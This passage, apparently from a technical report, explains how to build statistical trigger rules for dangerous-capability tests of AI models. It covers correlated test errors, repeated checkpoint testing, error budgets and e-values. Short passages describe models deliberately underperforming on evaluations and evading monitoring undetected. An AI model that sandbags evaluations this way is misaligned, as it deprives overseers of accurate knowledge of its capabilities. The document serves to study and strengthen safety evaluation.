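An all-of rule is safe only if nobody can supply the missing skill. An experienced intruder who already knows how to move through a network undetected needs only a model that can break in, so the developer should give breaking in its own trigger. The same applies if another available model has the missing skill. The full rule may therefore combine all three forms, for example "two of four tests for skill A and two of four for skill B, or three of eight for capability C".

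### Showing that every capability is absent

So far, the trigger has required evidence of danger. The alternative default, "dangerous until shown safe", requires evidence of safety for every capability. Statisticians have studied the two defaults together.

Roy (1953), in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*, developed a way of building tests that later authors, including Olkin and Tomsky (1981) in *A New Class of Multivariate Tests Based on the Union-Intersection Principle*, call the union-intersection principle. The default hypothesis is that several claims all hold (an intersection), and the analyst rejects it if any component test rejects its own claim. *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, gives the example of the two-sided t-test, which rejects a proposed average if the data are either too high or too low. For a trigger rule, the default is that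 the model is safe in hacking, biology and every other field tested, and one convincing crossing refutes it. This is the any-of rule, which needs a correction such as Bonferroni's.

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) analyzes the reverse problem, using upholstery fabric as the example. A buyer wants fabric that meets several standards, such as strength, colorfastness and fire resistance, and presumes that it fails at least one until the evidence shows otherwise. This presumption is a union: the fabric fails the first standard, or the second, or another. Berger's rule is to test each standard at the 5% level and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. The chance of accepting bad fabric is then at most 5%, with no correction for multiple tests. Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test.

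Suppose a model is dangerous in at least one capability, say hacking. The developer clears the model only if every test clears it, and the hacking test wrongly does so at most 5% of the time. Requiring the biology test and all the others to clear it too can only make a wrong clearance less likely. The chance of wrongly clearing the model therefore stays at or below 5%, however many capabilities are tested.

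This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent. Berger stresses that this is useful for fabric, where a realistic joint model would be very hard to write down because some measurements are counts, others are continuous and several are probably correlated. A suite that combines question sets with laboratory trials has the same problem. The argument also extends to nested rules. If the procedure clears a model only when every group of tests does, its miss rate can't exceed the highest miss rate among the groups, however the groups are correlated. Correlation within a group still matters, because it changes that group's miss rate. The bound also depends on the developer being right about each miss rate, and weak elicitation can make them all higher than the developer thinks.

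Berger shows that the 5% limit is not needlessly strict, because the risk reaches 5% when the product just fails one standard and easily meets all the others. For an AI model, this means having one capability exactly at the danger threshold and the rest far below it. A model at the threshold in two capabilities is easier to catch. If the tests err independently, the chance of clearing it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

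Acting on a single crossing causes more false alarms, and how many depends on how far below the thresholds safe models are. Suppose there are ten capabilities, each with an independent test like the earlier one of 50 hacking tasks, where the danger threshold was 40% and a model had to solve 13 or fewer to be cleared. A model that can solve 10% of the tasks in every field sets off at least one false alarm 0.3% of the time. One that can solve 20% does so 69% of the time, although its success rate is half of what experts consider dangerous. False alarms therefore become common as models improve, well before the models are dangerous. Larger tests would help because they can distinguish 20% from 40% more reliably.

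Combining the same results more cleverly helps less. Berger reviews a 1952 theorem of Lehmann's about *monotone* rules, in which better results never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Under certain conditions, no monotone rule with the same 5% limit accepts more good products than the simple one. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs a test with the same error limit that rejects the default more often than the standard likelihood ratio test whenever the default is false. Where Lehmann's conditions hold, though, a test can improve on the simple rule in this way only if it is not monotone. A developer who used such a test could clear one model but stop another that scored lower on every dangerous-capability test, which would be difficult to defend to a regulator.

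Goyal and Ray (2026) use both constructions in *Mind the Cap*, a study of how limits on a language model's output length affect whether it is better to reason in a foreign language or translate the problem into English first. To claim that the better strategy changed with the limit, they needed a significant difference in each direction, so they used an intersection-union test, which takes the larger of the two p-values. To claim an effect in at least one of three languages, they used the largest standardized effect and adjusted for having picked the largest. The same distinction applies to a developer's claims that "every capability is absent" and that "at least one is present".

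### Votes or scores

Counting crossings discards how far each score was from its threshold. Suppose four tests measure the same capability and their scores follow the normal model used earlier. Measured from the safe average, the threshold is at 1.64 standard deviations and the dangerous average is at 2.17. A model that scores 1.5 on all four tests crosses no thresholds. Four non-crossings are about 100 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so counting crossings would treat the result as evidence of safety. But the scores themselves are about 37 times as likely from a dangerous model, which makes them strong evidence of danger.

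Pooling the scores keeps this information. If the developer averages the four scores and sets the threshold to give the same 1.4% false-alarm rate as a two-of-four vote, the miss rate falls from 8.4% to 1.6%. Kallas reports the same pattern for sensor networks, where "soft" rules that combine detailed readings outperform "hard" rules that combine yes-or-no votes. Sensors often send only votes to save bandwidth, but AI developers don't have this constraint because they already have the scores.

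They may have other reasons to prefer votes. Pooling requires a common scale, and it isn't obvious how many points on a virology quiz equal one extra success in a laboratory trial. A single broken test can also dominate an average. If leaked questions push one score to 5 standard deviations above the safe average, the pooled rule fires even if the other three scores are average, while the two-of-four vote counts one crossing and doesn't fire. Capping each test's contribution to the average would limit this effect and still give near-misses some weight. Even with a cap, pooling should stay within one capability, since averaging across different dangers dilutes a high score in one of them.

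A *weighted vote* is a compromise for tests of unequal quality. Under the Chair-Varshney rule, which Kallas describes, each crossing adds log((1 − b) / a) to a total and each non-crossing adds log(b / (1 − a)), a negative number. The trigger fires if the total exceeds a limit. With natural logarithms, a crossing on one of the example tests adds 2.64 and a non-crossing subtracts 1.15. A crossing adds 4.50 on a better test, with a = 1% and b = 10%, and 0.92 on a poor test, with a = 20% and b = 50%. One crossing on the better test therefore adds more than four crossings on poor tests.

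When all the tests have the same error rates, the weighted vote reduces to a k-of-n rule, and the total shows how strongly each number of crossings points to a safe or a dangerous model. For the twenty example tests, the total becomes positive, favoring "dangerous", at seven crossings. If the tests err independently, a safe model is about 118,000 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce exactly three crossings. A three-of-twenty rule would then be extremely cautious, and only very harmful misses or a very high share of dangerous models could justify it. But a dangerous model that hides from most of the tests at once could easily cross just three, and the weights don't account for that.

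## What changes when the tests err together?

The tests in a suite usually have parts in common, so most of them can miss a dangerous model at once. A fault in a shared part distorts every score that depends on it, and more tests built the same way will repeat the error.

### Why tests share errors

Tests may have the same authors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes three automated evaluations of whether the model could help someone produce a known biological weapon. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, contributed to all three. If its experts misjudged which skills would-be attackers lack, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

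Tests may also err together because they share a format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Some benchmarks with similar task structures or scoring produced more similar rankings than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A suite of multiple-choice quizzes may therefore partly measure how well a model handles that format.

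The scaffold around a model can raise or lower many scores together. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much such effects disturb model rankings. In simplified form, their measure of a ranking's reliability is

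M / (M + T / tasks + S / scaffolds + R / (tasks × scaffolds)).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and R but doesn't change S / scaffolds. With the few scaffolds in the data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scaffold errors affect a fixed danger threshold more than a ranking, because a poor scaffold that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking but can still cause missed triggers.

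Graders share errors too, even when they are different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

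9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Giving each test its own AI judge would therefore remove only some of the shared errors.

The tests also all examine the same model, so its behavior can skew them all. Anthropic found that its red teaming, trials with human users and automated tests for known biological weapons were all prone to refusals, so it took several scores from an earlier version of the model without the safety training. Deliberate underperformance would be harder to work around. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a model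 did this on every test, the whole suite would understate its abilities, however varied the tasks, scaffolds and graders were.

### A model with one hidden factor

Pollanen represents all these causes with a single hidden factor. For model i and test j, a hidden score determines whether the model avoids crossing the threshold:

S_ij = √ρ × θ_i + √(1 − ρ) × ε_ij.

Here θ_i (theta) is the hidden factor, which has one value for each model and affects all its tests, and ε_ij (epsilon) is noise that affects only one test. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight ρ (rho) is the *latent correlation*. At 0 the tests err independently, and at 1 they share all their error. The model stays below the test's threshold if S_ij exceeds a cutoff c, which is chosen to give the right per-test error rate. A high θ makes the tests more likely to miss a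 dangerous model's capability and less likely to raise a false alarm on a safe model.

Once θ is fixed, the tests err independently, and each has the same chance of not crossing:

Φ((√ρ × θ − c) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formulas for independent tests then give the chance that the trigger fires for that θ, and averaging over all values of θ gives the rate for the whole group of safe or dangerous models.

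Suppose ρ is 0.3 and each test misses 30% of dangerous models, as in the twenty-test example. If a dangerous model has the average θ of 0, each test misses it 27% of the time, and a three-of-twenty rule almost never misses it. Only about one dangerous model in 44 has a θ above 2. At a θ of 2, each test misses the model 75% of the time and the rule misses it about 10% of the time. At a θ of 3, those figures are 91% and 73%. Most missed triggers therefore come from a small minority of models that are unusually hard to detect.

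### Twenty correlated tests

Pollanen describes a "release gate" that a model must pass. A pass-all gate, which releases only models that pass every test, is an any-of trigger. A false clearance is a missed trigger, and a rejected good model is a false alarm. A gate that requires 18 passes out of 20 is a three-of-twenty trigger. In these terms, Pollanen's calculations for the twenty example tests are:

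| Crossings required | False alarm, ρ = 0 | False alarm, ρ = 0.3 | Missed trigger, ρ = 0 | Missed trigger, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 64% | 45% | 3 in 100 billion | 0.09% |
| 2 | 26% | 23% | 2 in a billion | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 13% | 4 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 5 in 10 million | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 6 in a million | 2.9% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 6.6% |

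Correlation reduces the any-of rule's false alarms because it concentrates the false crossings in fewer safe models. Those models then have several crossings each, so a rule that requires at least three crossings produces more false alarms. Misses increase in every row of the table. With independent tests, requiring any number of crossings from four to ten keeps both error rates below 2%. At a latent correlation of 0.3, no requirement keeps both below 4%.

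Torrado (2026) proves in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* that dependence cannot improve or worsen every k-of-n system at once, which is why false alarms fall in some rows and rise in others. For a safe model, the chances of at least one crossing, at least two, and so on up to twenty always add up to the average number of crossings, which is one in this example whatever the correlation. The chances in the first two rows fall by a combined 23 percentage points, so the chances under the rules that require three or more crossings must rise by the same total.

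Correlation also creates a tradeoff for misses, helping rules that require very many crossings and harming those that require few. An all-of rule, which missed 99.9% of dangerous models when the tests were independent, misses about 93% at a latent correlation of 0.3, though it is still useless at that rate.

Correlated errors also make small groups of tests less reliable. With independent tests, a two-of-four rule for a single capability has a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a miss rate of 8.4%. At a latent correlation of 0.3, these rise to 3.1% and 15%. With five such groups and no correlation between them, the same correlation within each group raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 6.8% to 14%.

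Pollanen warns that replacing twenty correlated tests with a single, smaller "effective" number of independent ones, as Kohli does for judges, generally cannot reproduce both error rates. Under the any-of rule at ρ = 0.3, the twenty tests produce as many false alarms as 11 or 12 independent tests, but as many misses as about six. A developer who used the larger number to estimate misses would greatly underestimate them.

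### The price of a trustworthy clearance

Pollanen also calculates *precision*, the share of cleared models that are in fact acceptable. If the pool contains Ω (omega) unacceptable models for each acceptable one,

precision = 1 / (1 + Ω × missed-trigger rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)).

Pollanen's main example has 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one. To reach 99% precision, the trigger may then clear unacceptable models at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it clears acceptable ones. Under an any-of trigger, this requires the following number of tests:

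| Latent correlation | Tests needed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 90% |

No developer is likely to have 5,182 tests of one capability, and such a suite would stop nine in ten acceptable models. If the tests are independent, a suite of 20 with a more lenient rule that requires six crossings can reach 99% precision and still clear nearly every acceptable model. But at a latent correlation of 0.3, no rule reaches the target with 20 or 40 tests. With 80 tests, only the any-of rule does, and it stops 72% of acceptable models.

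Misjudging the correlation can have serious consequences. Pollanen imagines a team with 500 checkpoints, ten of them acceptable, and twelve tests with the usual error rates. The team assumes a latent correlation of 0.2, but the true value is 0.4.

| Trigger rule | Latent correlation | False-alarm rate | Unacceptable checkpoints cleared, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 12 | 0.2 (assumed) | 38% | 0.4 | 94% |
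| Any of 12 | 0.4 (actual) | 31% | 4.3 | 62% |
| 2 of 12 | 0.2 (assumed) | 14% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 2 of 12 | 0.4 (actual) | 14% | 12.8 | 40% |

Under the any-of rule, guessing the correlation wrong lowers precision by 32 percentage points. Switching from one required crossing to two lowers it by 15 points if the assumed correlation is right. The comparison depends on the size of each change, since requiring three crossings would lower it by 37 points, slightly more than the wrong guess. But the team knows which rule it chose, and it couldn't tell from a single checkpoint's results that the correlation is wrong.

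The precision figures also depend heavily on the share of acceptable models in the pool. Most of Pollanen's candidates are unacceptable, as might happen when a team looks for the few good checkpoints in a large training sweep. A developer screening for a rare dangerous capability could have a pool of mostly acceptable models. At a latent correlation of 0.3, a three-of-twenty rule has a precision of 50% in Pollanen's pool but 99% in a pool with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable models. The false-alarm and miss rates are the same in both pools, so they are a better basis for comparing trigger rules.

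### Where one factor is too simple

All these figures are calculated from illustrative values. Pollanen gives every test the same error rates and uses one latent correlation for both safe and dangerous models. In practice the correlations could differ, because weak elicitation mainly makes tests miss dangerous models together, while a lenient grader mainly makes them raise false alarms together. Pollanen notes that if the correlations differ, a stricter gate no longer guarantees higher precision.

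A single factor also makes every pair of tests equally correlated. Real tests may fall into clusters, with some sharing a scaffold and others sharing a task author. Pollanen says that a model with several factors could represent this, but the calculations would be harder.

Perhaps the most worrying simplification is the assumption that no dangerous model can hide on every test. With one factor and a latent correlation below 1, every dangerous model has some chance of crossing each test's threshold, so enough tests will expose it under an any-of rule. But if 1% of dangerous models deliberately stay below the threshold on every test, the miss rate cannot fall below 1%, even with 5,182 tests.

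Measuring every pair of tests would also not establish how often all the tests err together. Suppose each of three tests has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they err independently, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. But the errors could instead follow one of four equally likely patterns: all three tests miss it, only the first does, only the second does, or only the third does. Every pair of tests would still look independent, yet all three would miss the model 25% of the time. Torrado shows the same effect in five-component systems, where adding a four-way dependence changes reliability without changing any pairwise relationship. The change is at most about two percentage points in the family of distributions that Torrado uses, which allows only weak dependence. It can be larger in other families, as the three-test example shows.

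### Why leaderboards do not reveal the correlation

Correlated scores on public leaderboards are weak evidence that tests err together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, but this factor largely reflects how capable each model is. Good tests of one capability should agree about which models are strong, even if their errors are unrelated.

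In the example of twenty tests, the raw correlation can be misleading. Suppose half the models in a pool are dangerous, and the tests err independently within the dangerous and safe groups. Dangerous models cross each test's threshold 70% of the time and safe models 5%, so the crossings on any two tests have a correlation of 0.45 across the whole pool, but the latent correlation that matters for the trigger rule is zero.

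To measure how strongly the tests' errors correlate, a developer must first sort models into safe and dangerous by some independent standard, then estimate the correlation within each group. Pollanen suggests sorting by a held-out criterion. For dangerous capabilities, this might be a realistic trial with human participants, though the estimates would only be as good as the trial's results. Older, weaker models could easily provide safe examples, but their errors may not resemble those of a new model close to the threshold.

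The observed correlation between crossings also understates the latent one. In the twenty-test example, a latent correlation of 0.3 produces an observed correlation of about 0.18 among dangerous models and 0.10 among safe ones. That 0.10 corresponds to a rise in the three-of-twenty rule's false alarms from 7.5% to 13%, yet a developer might dismiss it as negligible. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) warn in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that differences in failure rates can even reverse which of two conditions appears more strongly correlated.

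### Changing one shared part at a time

Experiments can detect some shared errors without any labeled models. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

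A developer could apply the same method to a suite by rerunning it with a second scaffold, then with a second grader. If many scores rise together under the new scaffold, the old one was a common cause of low scores, and the developer can spread the tests across several scaffolds to remedy this. This is probably the most practical check available, though it cannot reveal errors that both scaffolds share. The developer should also run the comparison on a stable setup. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists leftover state, caches and exhausted computing resources among the faults that make supposedly separate trials depend on each other.

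### Guarantees need many labeled models

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the true dependence has a different form from the one the one-factor model assumes, fitting the model to more data can narrow the confidence interval for reliability around the wrong value.

The alternative is to assume nothing about dependence, but the resulting limits are very wide. If a developer knows only that each of the twenty tests has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, they can conclude only that a three-of-twenty rule's false-alarm and miss rates are each at most 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such limits by measuring how often components succeed or fail together and calculating the worst case that fits the measurements. In a four-stage system, going from ten such measurements to fourteen raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. For a trigger rule, the measurements would have to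 come from models already known to be safe or dangerous.

Pollanen also describes a direct check, which applies the complete rule to labeled models and counts its mistakes. If the trigger fires for all N dangerous models in the sample, the upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − e^(1/N),

where e is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Pollanen considers a team choosing among 20 candidate rules with 95% confidence overall. Each rule needs one limit for misses and one for false alarms, so e is 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. Suppose the team wants 99% precision in a pool with 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one, and has already established that its rule clears at least 30% of acceptable models. The miss rate must then be below about 3 in 100,000, and proving this takes roughly 221,000 labeled unacceptable models without a single miss.

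That number reflects an extreme pool and a demanding target. With equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable models, the same calculation gives about 2,200. A developer who chooses one rule in advance and only wants 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of dangerous models needs to test it on 299 dangerous models, again with no misses. For a new dangerous capability, even 299 models would probably be too many to find, since few would have it. Saving many checkpoints from one training run would not make up the shortfall, because their errors are related, so they do not automatically count as independent examples.

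## What happens when every new checkpoint is tested?

If a developer runs 20 tests at each of ten checkpoints, a safe model has 200 chances to cross a threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test and independent errors, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%. A developer who treats any single crossing as a trigger should therefore expect at least one false alarm during training.

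Requiring more crossings helps, but false alarms still build up from one checkpoint to the next:

| Crossings required | False alarm at one safe checkpoint | False alarm at one or more of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 64% | more than 99.99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 54% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% |

A three-of-twenty rule is more likely than not to raise at least one false alarm over ten safe checkpoints, even though its error rate may look tolerable for a single release. These figures assume that each checkpoint produces new errors, and whether it does depends on which parts of the testing the developer repeats.

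### New data, new tasks and old tasks

When an evaluator collects more results on a single model and checks the growing total several times, the total changes slowly because each check includes the earlier results. If a developer instead tests each new checkpoint on newly written tasks, the errors are mostly new, apart from those due to a shared scaffold or grader. When the same tasks are run on every checkpoint, part of the error carries over from one checkpoint to the next.

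In the earlier example of a 50-task test, the choice of tasks accounted for 64% of the variance of a single run. If the chosen tasks raise or lower every checkpoint's score by the same amount, the errors at any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.64. The next table uses this correlation in the one-factor model, for a single test with the usual error rates and ten checkpoints whose ability does not change.

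| | New tasks each time | Same tasks each time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model crosses at least once | 40% | 20% |
| Safe model that crossed at one checkpoint crosses at the next | 5% | 34% |
| Dangerous model never crosses | 6 in a million | 4.8% |

Reusing the same tasks at every checkpoint halves the chance of a false alarm, but any false alarm is then much more likely to recur and look like confirmation. About one in 21 dangerous models also goes undetected at all ten checkpoints, giving the developer ten reassuring results that all depend on the same unlucky choice of tasks.

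Medical researchers face a similar problem when they analyze the same patients twice. In a simulation in *Data Gluttony* (2025), when one-year survival showed a false difference, five-year survival did too 84.8% of the time. The paper suggests splitting the patients at random, then running the first analysis on one half and the follow-up on the other. A developer can do the same by holding back some tasks and using them only to check threshold crossings.

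Reusing a large set of tasks is often more sensible than using new ones at each checkpoint, provided that nobody counts the repeated results as independent evidence. With a pool of 500 tasks, a developer could use 50 new ones at each of ten checkpoints or all 500 every time. In the earlier example, the standard error of a single run would be 7.1 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.2 with 500. The reused set is therefore more accurate at every checkpoint, although its remaining error persists from one checkpoint to the next.

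### Looking repeatedly at one model

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often an analyst who repeatedly tests accumulating data will find an effect that does not exist. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their rate for tests at the 5% level as 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) lists rounded rates for other numbers of looks, along with the stricter level for each look that brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%. The table adds the rates for independent data.

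| Looks at the 5% level | False positive, accumulating data | False positive, independent data | Level per look that restores 5%, accumulating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% |

The false-alarm rate grows more slowly with accumulating data because each look reuses earlier data, but it still approaches 100% if the analyst never stops looking. The figures are for two-sided tests, which flag results that are either too high or too low. A danger threshold needs only a test for results that are too high, for which the rates are slightly lower but follow the same pattern.

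Pass/fail results behave similarly. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post from Statistics in Seattle, reproduced the 1969 calculations for such data by simulation, with a check after every result. The false-alarm rate, nominally 5%, rose to about 17% by 50 results and 26% by 150. An evaluator who checks the score after every task in a 50-task test and stops as soon as it looks alarming can therefore more than triple the false-alarm rate.

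Pocock's levels are correct only for accumulating data. If a developer applied the 1.06% level to ten checkpoints and tested each on new tasks, the results wouldn't overlap, and the chance of a false alarm would be 10% instead of 5%.

### Spending a fixed error budget

One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the checkpoints. Before training, the developer chooses a total for the run, such as 5%, and decides each checkpoint's share. At each checkpoint, the developer sets the trigger rule so that its false-alarm rate equals that share. As with the Bonferroni correction, the total limit holds however the errors are correlated, so the method also works when tasks are reused.

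Splitting a 5% false-alarm budget equally over ten checkpoints gives each one 0.5%. If danger is more plausible late in training, the developer could let the cumulative amount used grow with the square of the share of training completed. The first checkpoint then gets 0.05%, the fifth 0.45% and the tenth 0.95%. Either split works only if the error rates are estimated accurately. With independent tests, a five-of-twenty rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.26% per checkpoint, which fits an equal split. At a latent correlation of 0.3 the rate is 4.6%, so a single checkpoint would use up nearly the whole budget.

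When the data accumulate on one model, the overlap between looks allows a more generous split. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a *spending function*, which states how much of the total budget α an analyst may have used once a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. Two common choices, named after the rules they imitate, are:

- O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z / √t), where z is the two-sided threshold for a single look (1.96 for α = 5%)
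- Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t), where e is the constant 2.718

When 40% of the data has arrived, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function has released only 0.2 percentage points of a 5% false-alarm budget, while the Pocock-type function has released 2.6. At each look, the analyst sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false crossing at that look equals the newly released amount. The number of looks can change during testing because the function depends only on how much data has arrived.

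But the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. DeMets and Lan report that timing looks to exploit a trend can at worst double the error rate, although the increase is small with the usual functions. Drug researchers might be tempted to look more often when a result is close to significance. An AI developer who wants to release a model is instead tempted to postpone a look when a score approaches the threshold, which makes missed triggers more likely. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount that McPherson asked researchers in 1974 to fix the number and timing of looks in the trial protocol.

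A budget is harder to apply when nobody knows which checkpoint will be the last. The developer could give checkpoint number t a share of 5% / (t × (t + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first checkpoint gets 2.5%, but the tenth gets 0.045%, so the rule becomes less sensitive just as the models become more capable. Starting a new budget for each training run avoids this but causes more false alarms over the years.

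### Evidence that multiplies

E-values let a developer accumulate evidence without deciding in advance how many checkpoints to test. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define one as a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the default hypothesis (here, that the model is safe) is true. They interpret it as the payoff from a bet against that hypothesis. Someone who stakes $1 on the model being dangerous can't expect a profit if it is safe, so a large payoff is evidence of danger. A safe model produces an e-value of c or more with probability at most 1/c.

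For the twenty example tests, a natural bet pays a result's probability for a dangerous model divided by its probability for a safe one. The bet pays 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 for a crossing and 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32 for a non-crossing. The average payoff for a safe model is 0.05 × 14 + 0.95 × 0.32 = 1, as the definition requires.

Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they are correlated. Their product is also an e-value if they are independent, or if each averages at most 1 given the results before it. A developer can therefore average the e-values from the tests at one checkpoint, whose errors are often correlated, and multiply these averages across checkpoints. If j of the twenty tests cross their thresholds, the average is about 0.32 + 0.68 × j. One crossing, the usual number for a safe model, gives exactly 1 and leaves the running product unchanged.

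*Ville's inequality* guarantees that the chance of the running product ever reaching 1/α is at most α if the model is safe throughout, no matter how many checkpoints the developer tests. The developer can therefore limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% by raising the alarm only when the product reaches 20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses this guarantee to monitor forecasting models in use, where a daily check at the 5% level would almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year.

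In the following series, the model is safe for five checkpoints and dangerous from the sixth. The last two columns show refinements explained below.

| Checkpoint | Crossings | E-value | Running product | Product with restart | Product with spread stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
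| 5 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.17 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 8.53 | 1.43 | 14.4 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 14 | 9.89 | 14.2 | 142 | 22.3 |
| 8 | 13 | 9.21 | 131 | 1,309 | 206 |

The running product of e-values passes 20 at the eighth checkpoint, two checkpoints after the model became dangerous. A five-of-twenty rule would have raised an alarm at the sixth. The delay is partly due to averaging, which limits the e-value to 14 even when all twenty tests are crossed at one checkpoint. E-values are more useful when the signal is weak but persistent. A model that crosses three tests at every checkpoint never triggers a five-of-twenty rule, but its running product grows from 2.4 to 5.6, 13.3 and 31.5, passing 20 and raising an alarm at the fourth checkpoint.

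A developer who has only p-values can convert them to e-values. One of Vovk and Wang's formulas turns a p-value p into an e-value of 1 / (2√p), so 0.01 becomes 5. Reaching an e-value of 20 in a single step would take a p-value of about 0.0006, much smaller than the usual threshold of 0.05.

That strictness can make e-values miss real effects. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a drug trial with 20 planned looks and a 2.5% limit on false positives. Uncorrected methods produced false positives 13 to 15% of the time. Among the valid methods, e-values missed a real effect 28% of the time, compared with 14% for a rule designed around those 20 looks. E-values did better when the analyst monitored the data continuously. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 100 looks and found false positives in 37.6% of studies without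 correction and 2.2% with an e-value method, less than half the method's 5% limit. An error budget is therefore the better choice for a fixed testing schedule, and e-values suit a developer who can't predict how many checkpoints there will be.

### How old clearances delay new alarms

In the series above, the running product had fallen to 0.17 by the time the model became dangerous, so it had to climb from there to reach 20. Longer safe periods make this worse. If the tests err independently, a safe checkpoint typically multiplies the product by about 0.78. After 50 safe checkpoints the product is around 5 in a million, and a newly dangerous model needs about seven checkpoints to set off the alarm, instead of the two it would need if the product started from 1.

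Methods for *change detection* address this by assuming that the model starts out safe and may become dangerous at an unknown time. A classic one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". In the form that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize to e-values, the running product M follows the rule

M_t = e_t × max(M_(t−1), 1).

Whenever the product falls below 1, it is reset to 1 before the next checkpoint, so old evidence of safety cannot offset new evidence of danger. In the series, the product with these resets passes 20 at the seventh checkpoint.

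Restarting weakens what the alarm level guarantees, because a procedure that keeps restarting can eventually raise a false alarm even if the model stays safe forever. Statisticians therefore judge it by its *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm, and its *detection delay*, the time between the change and the alarm. Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm level of 20 gives an average run length of at least 20 checkpoints, a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

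A developer who wants to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a fixed number of checkpoints can raise the alarm level. Shin and colleagues' definition implies that this chance is at most the number of checkpoints divided by the alarm level. Ten checkpoints therefore require a level of 200, which the restarted product passes at the eighth checkpoint, no sooner than the ordinary product passes 20. Restarting helps more in longer sequences. Over 60 checkpoints the level would be 1,200, and if a model became dangerous after 50 safe checkpoints, the restarted product would reach that level in about four checkpoints, instead of the seven the ordinary product would need to raise an alarm.

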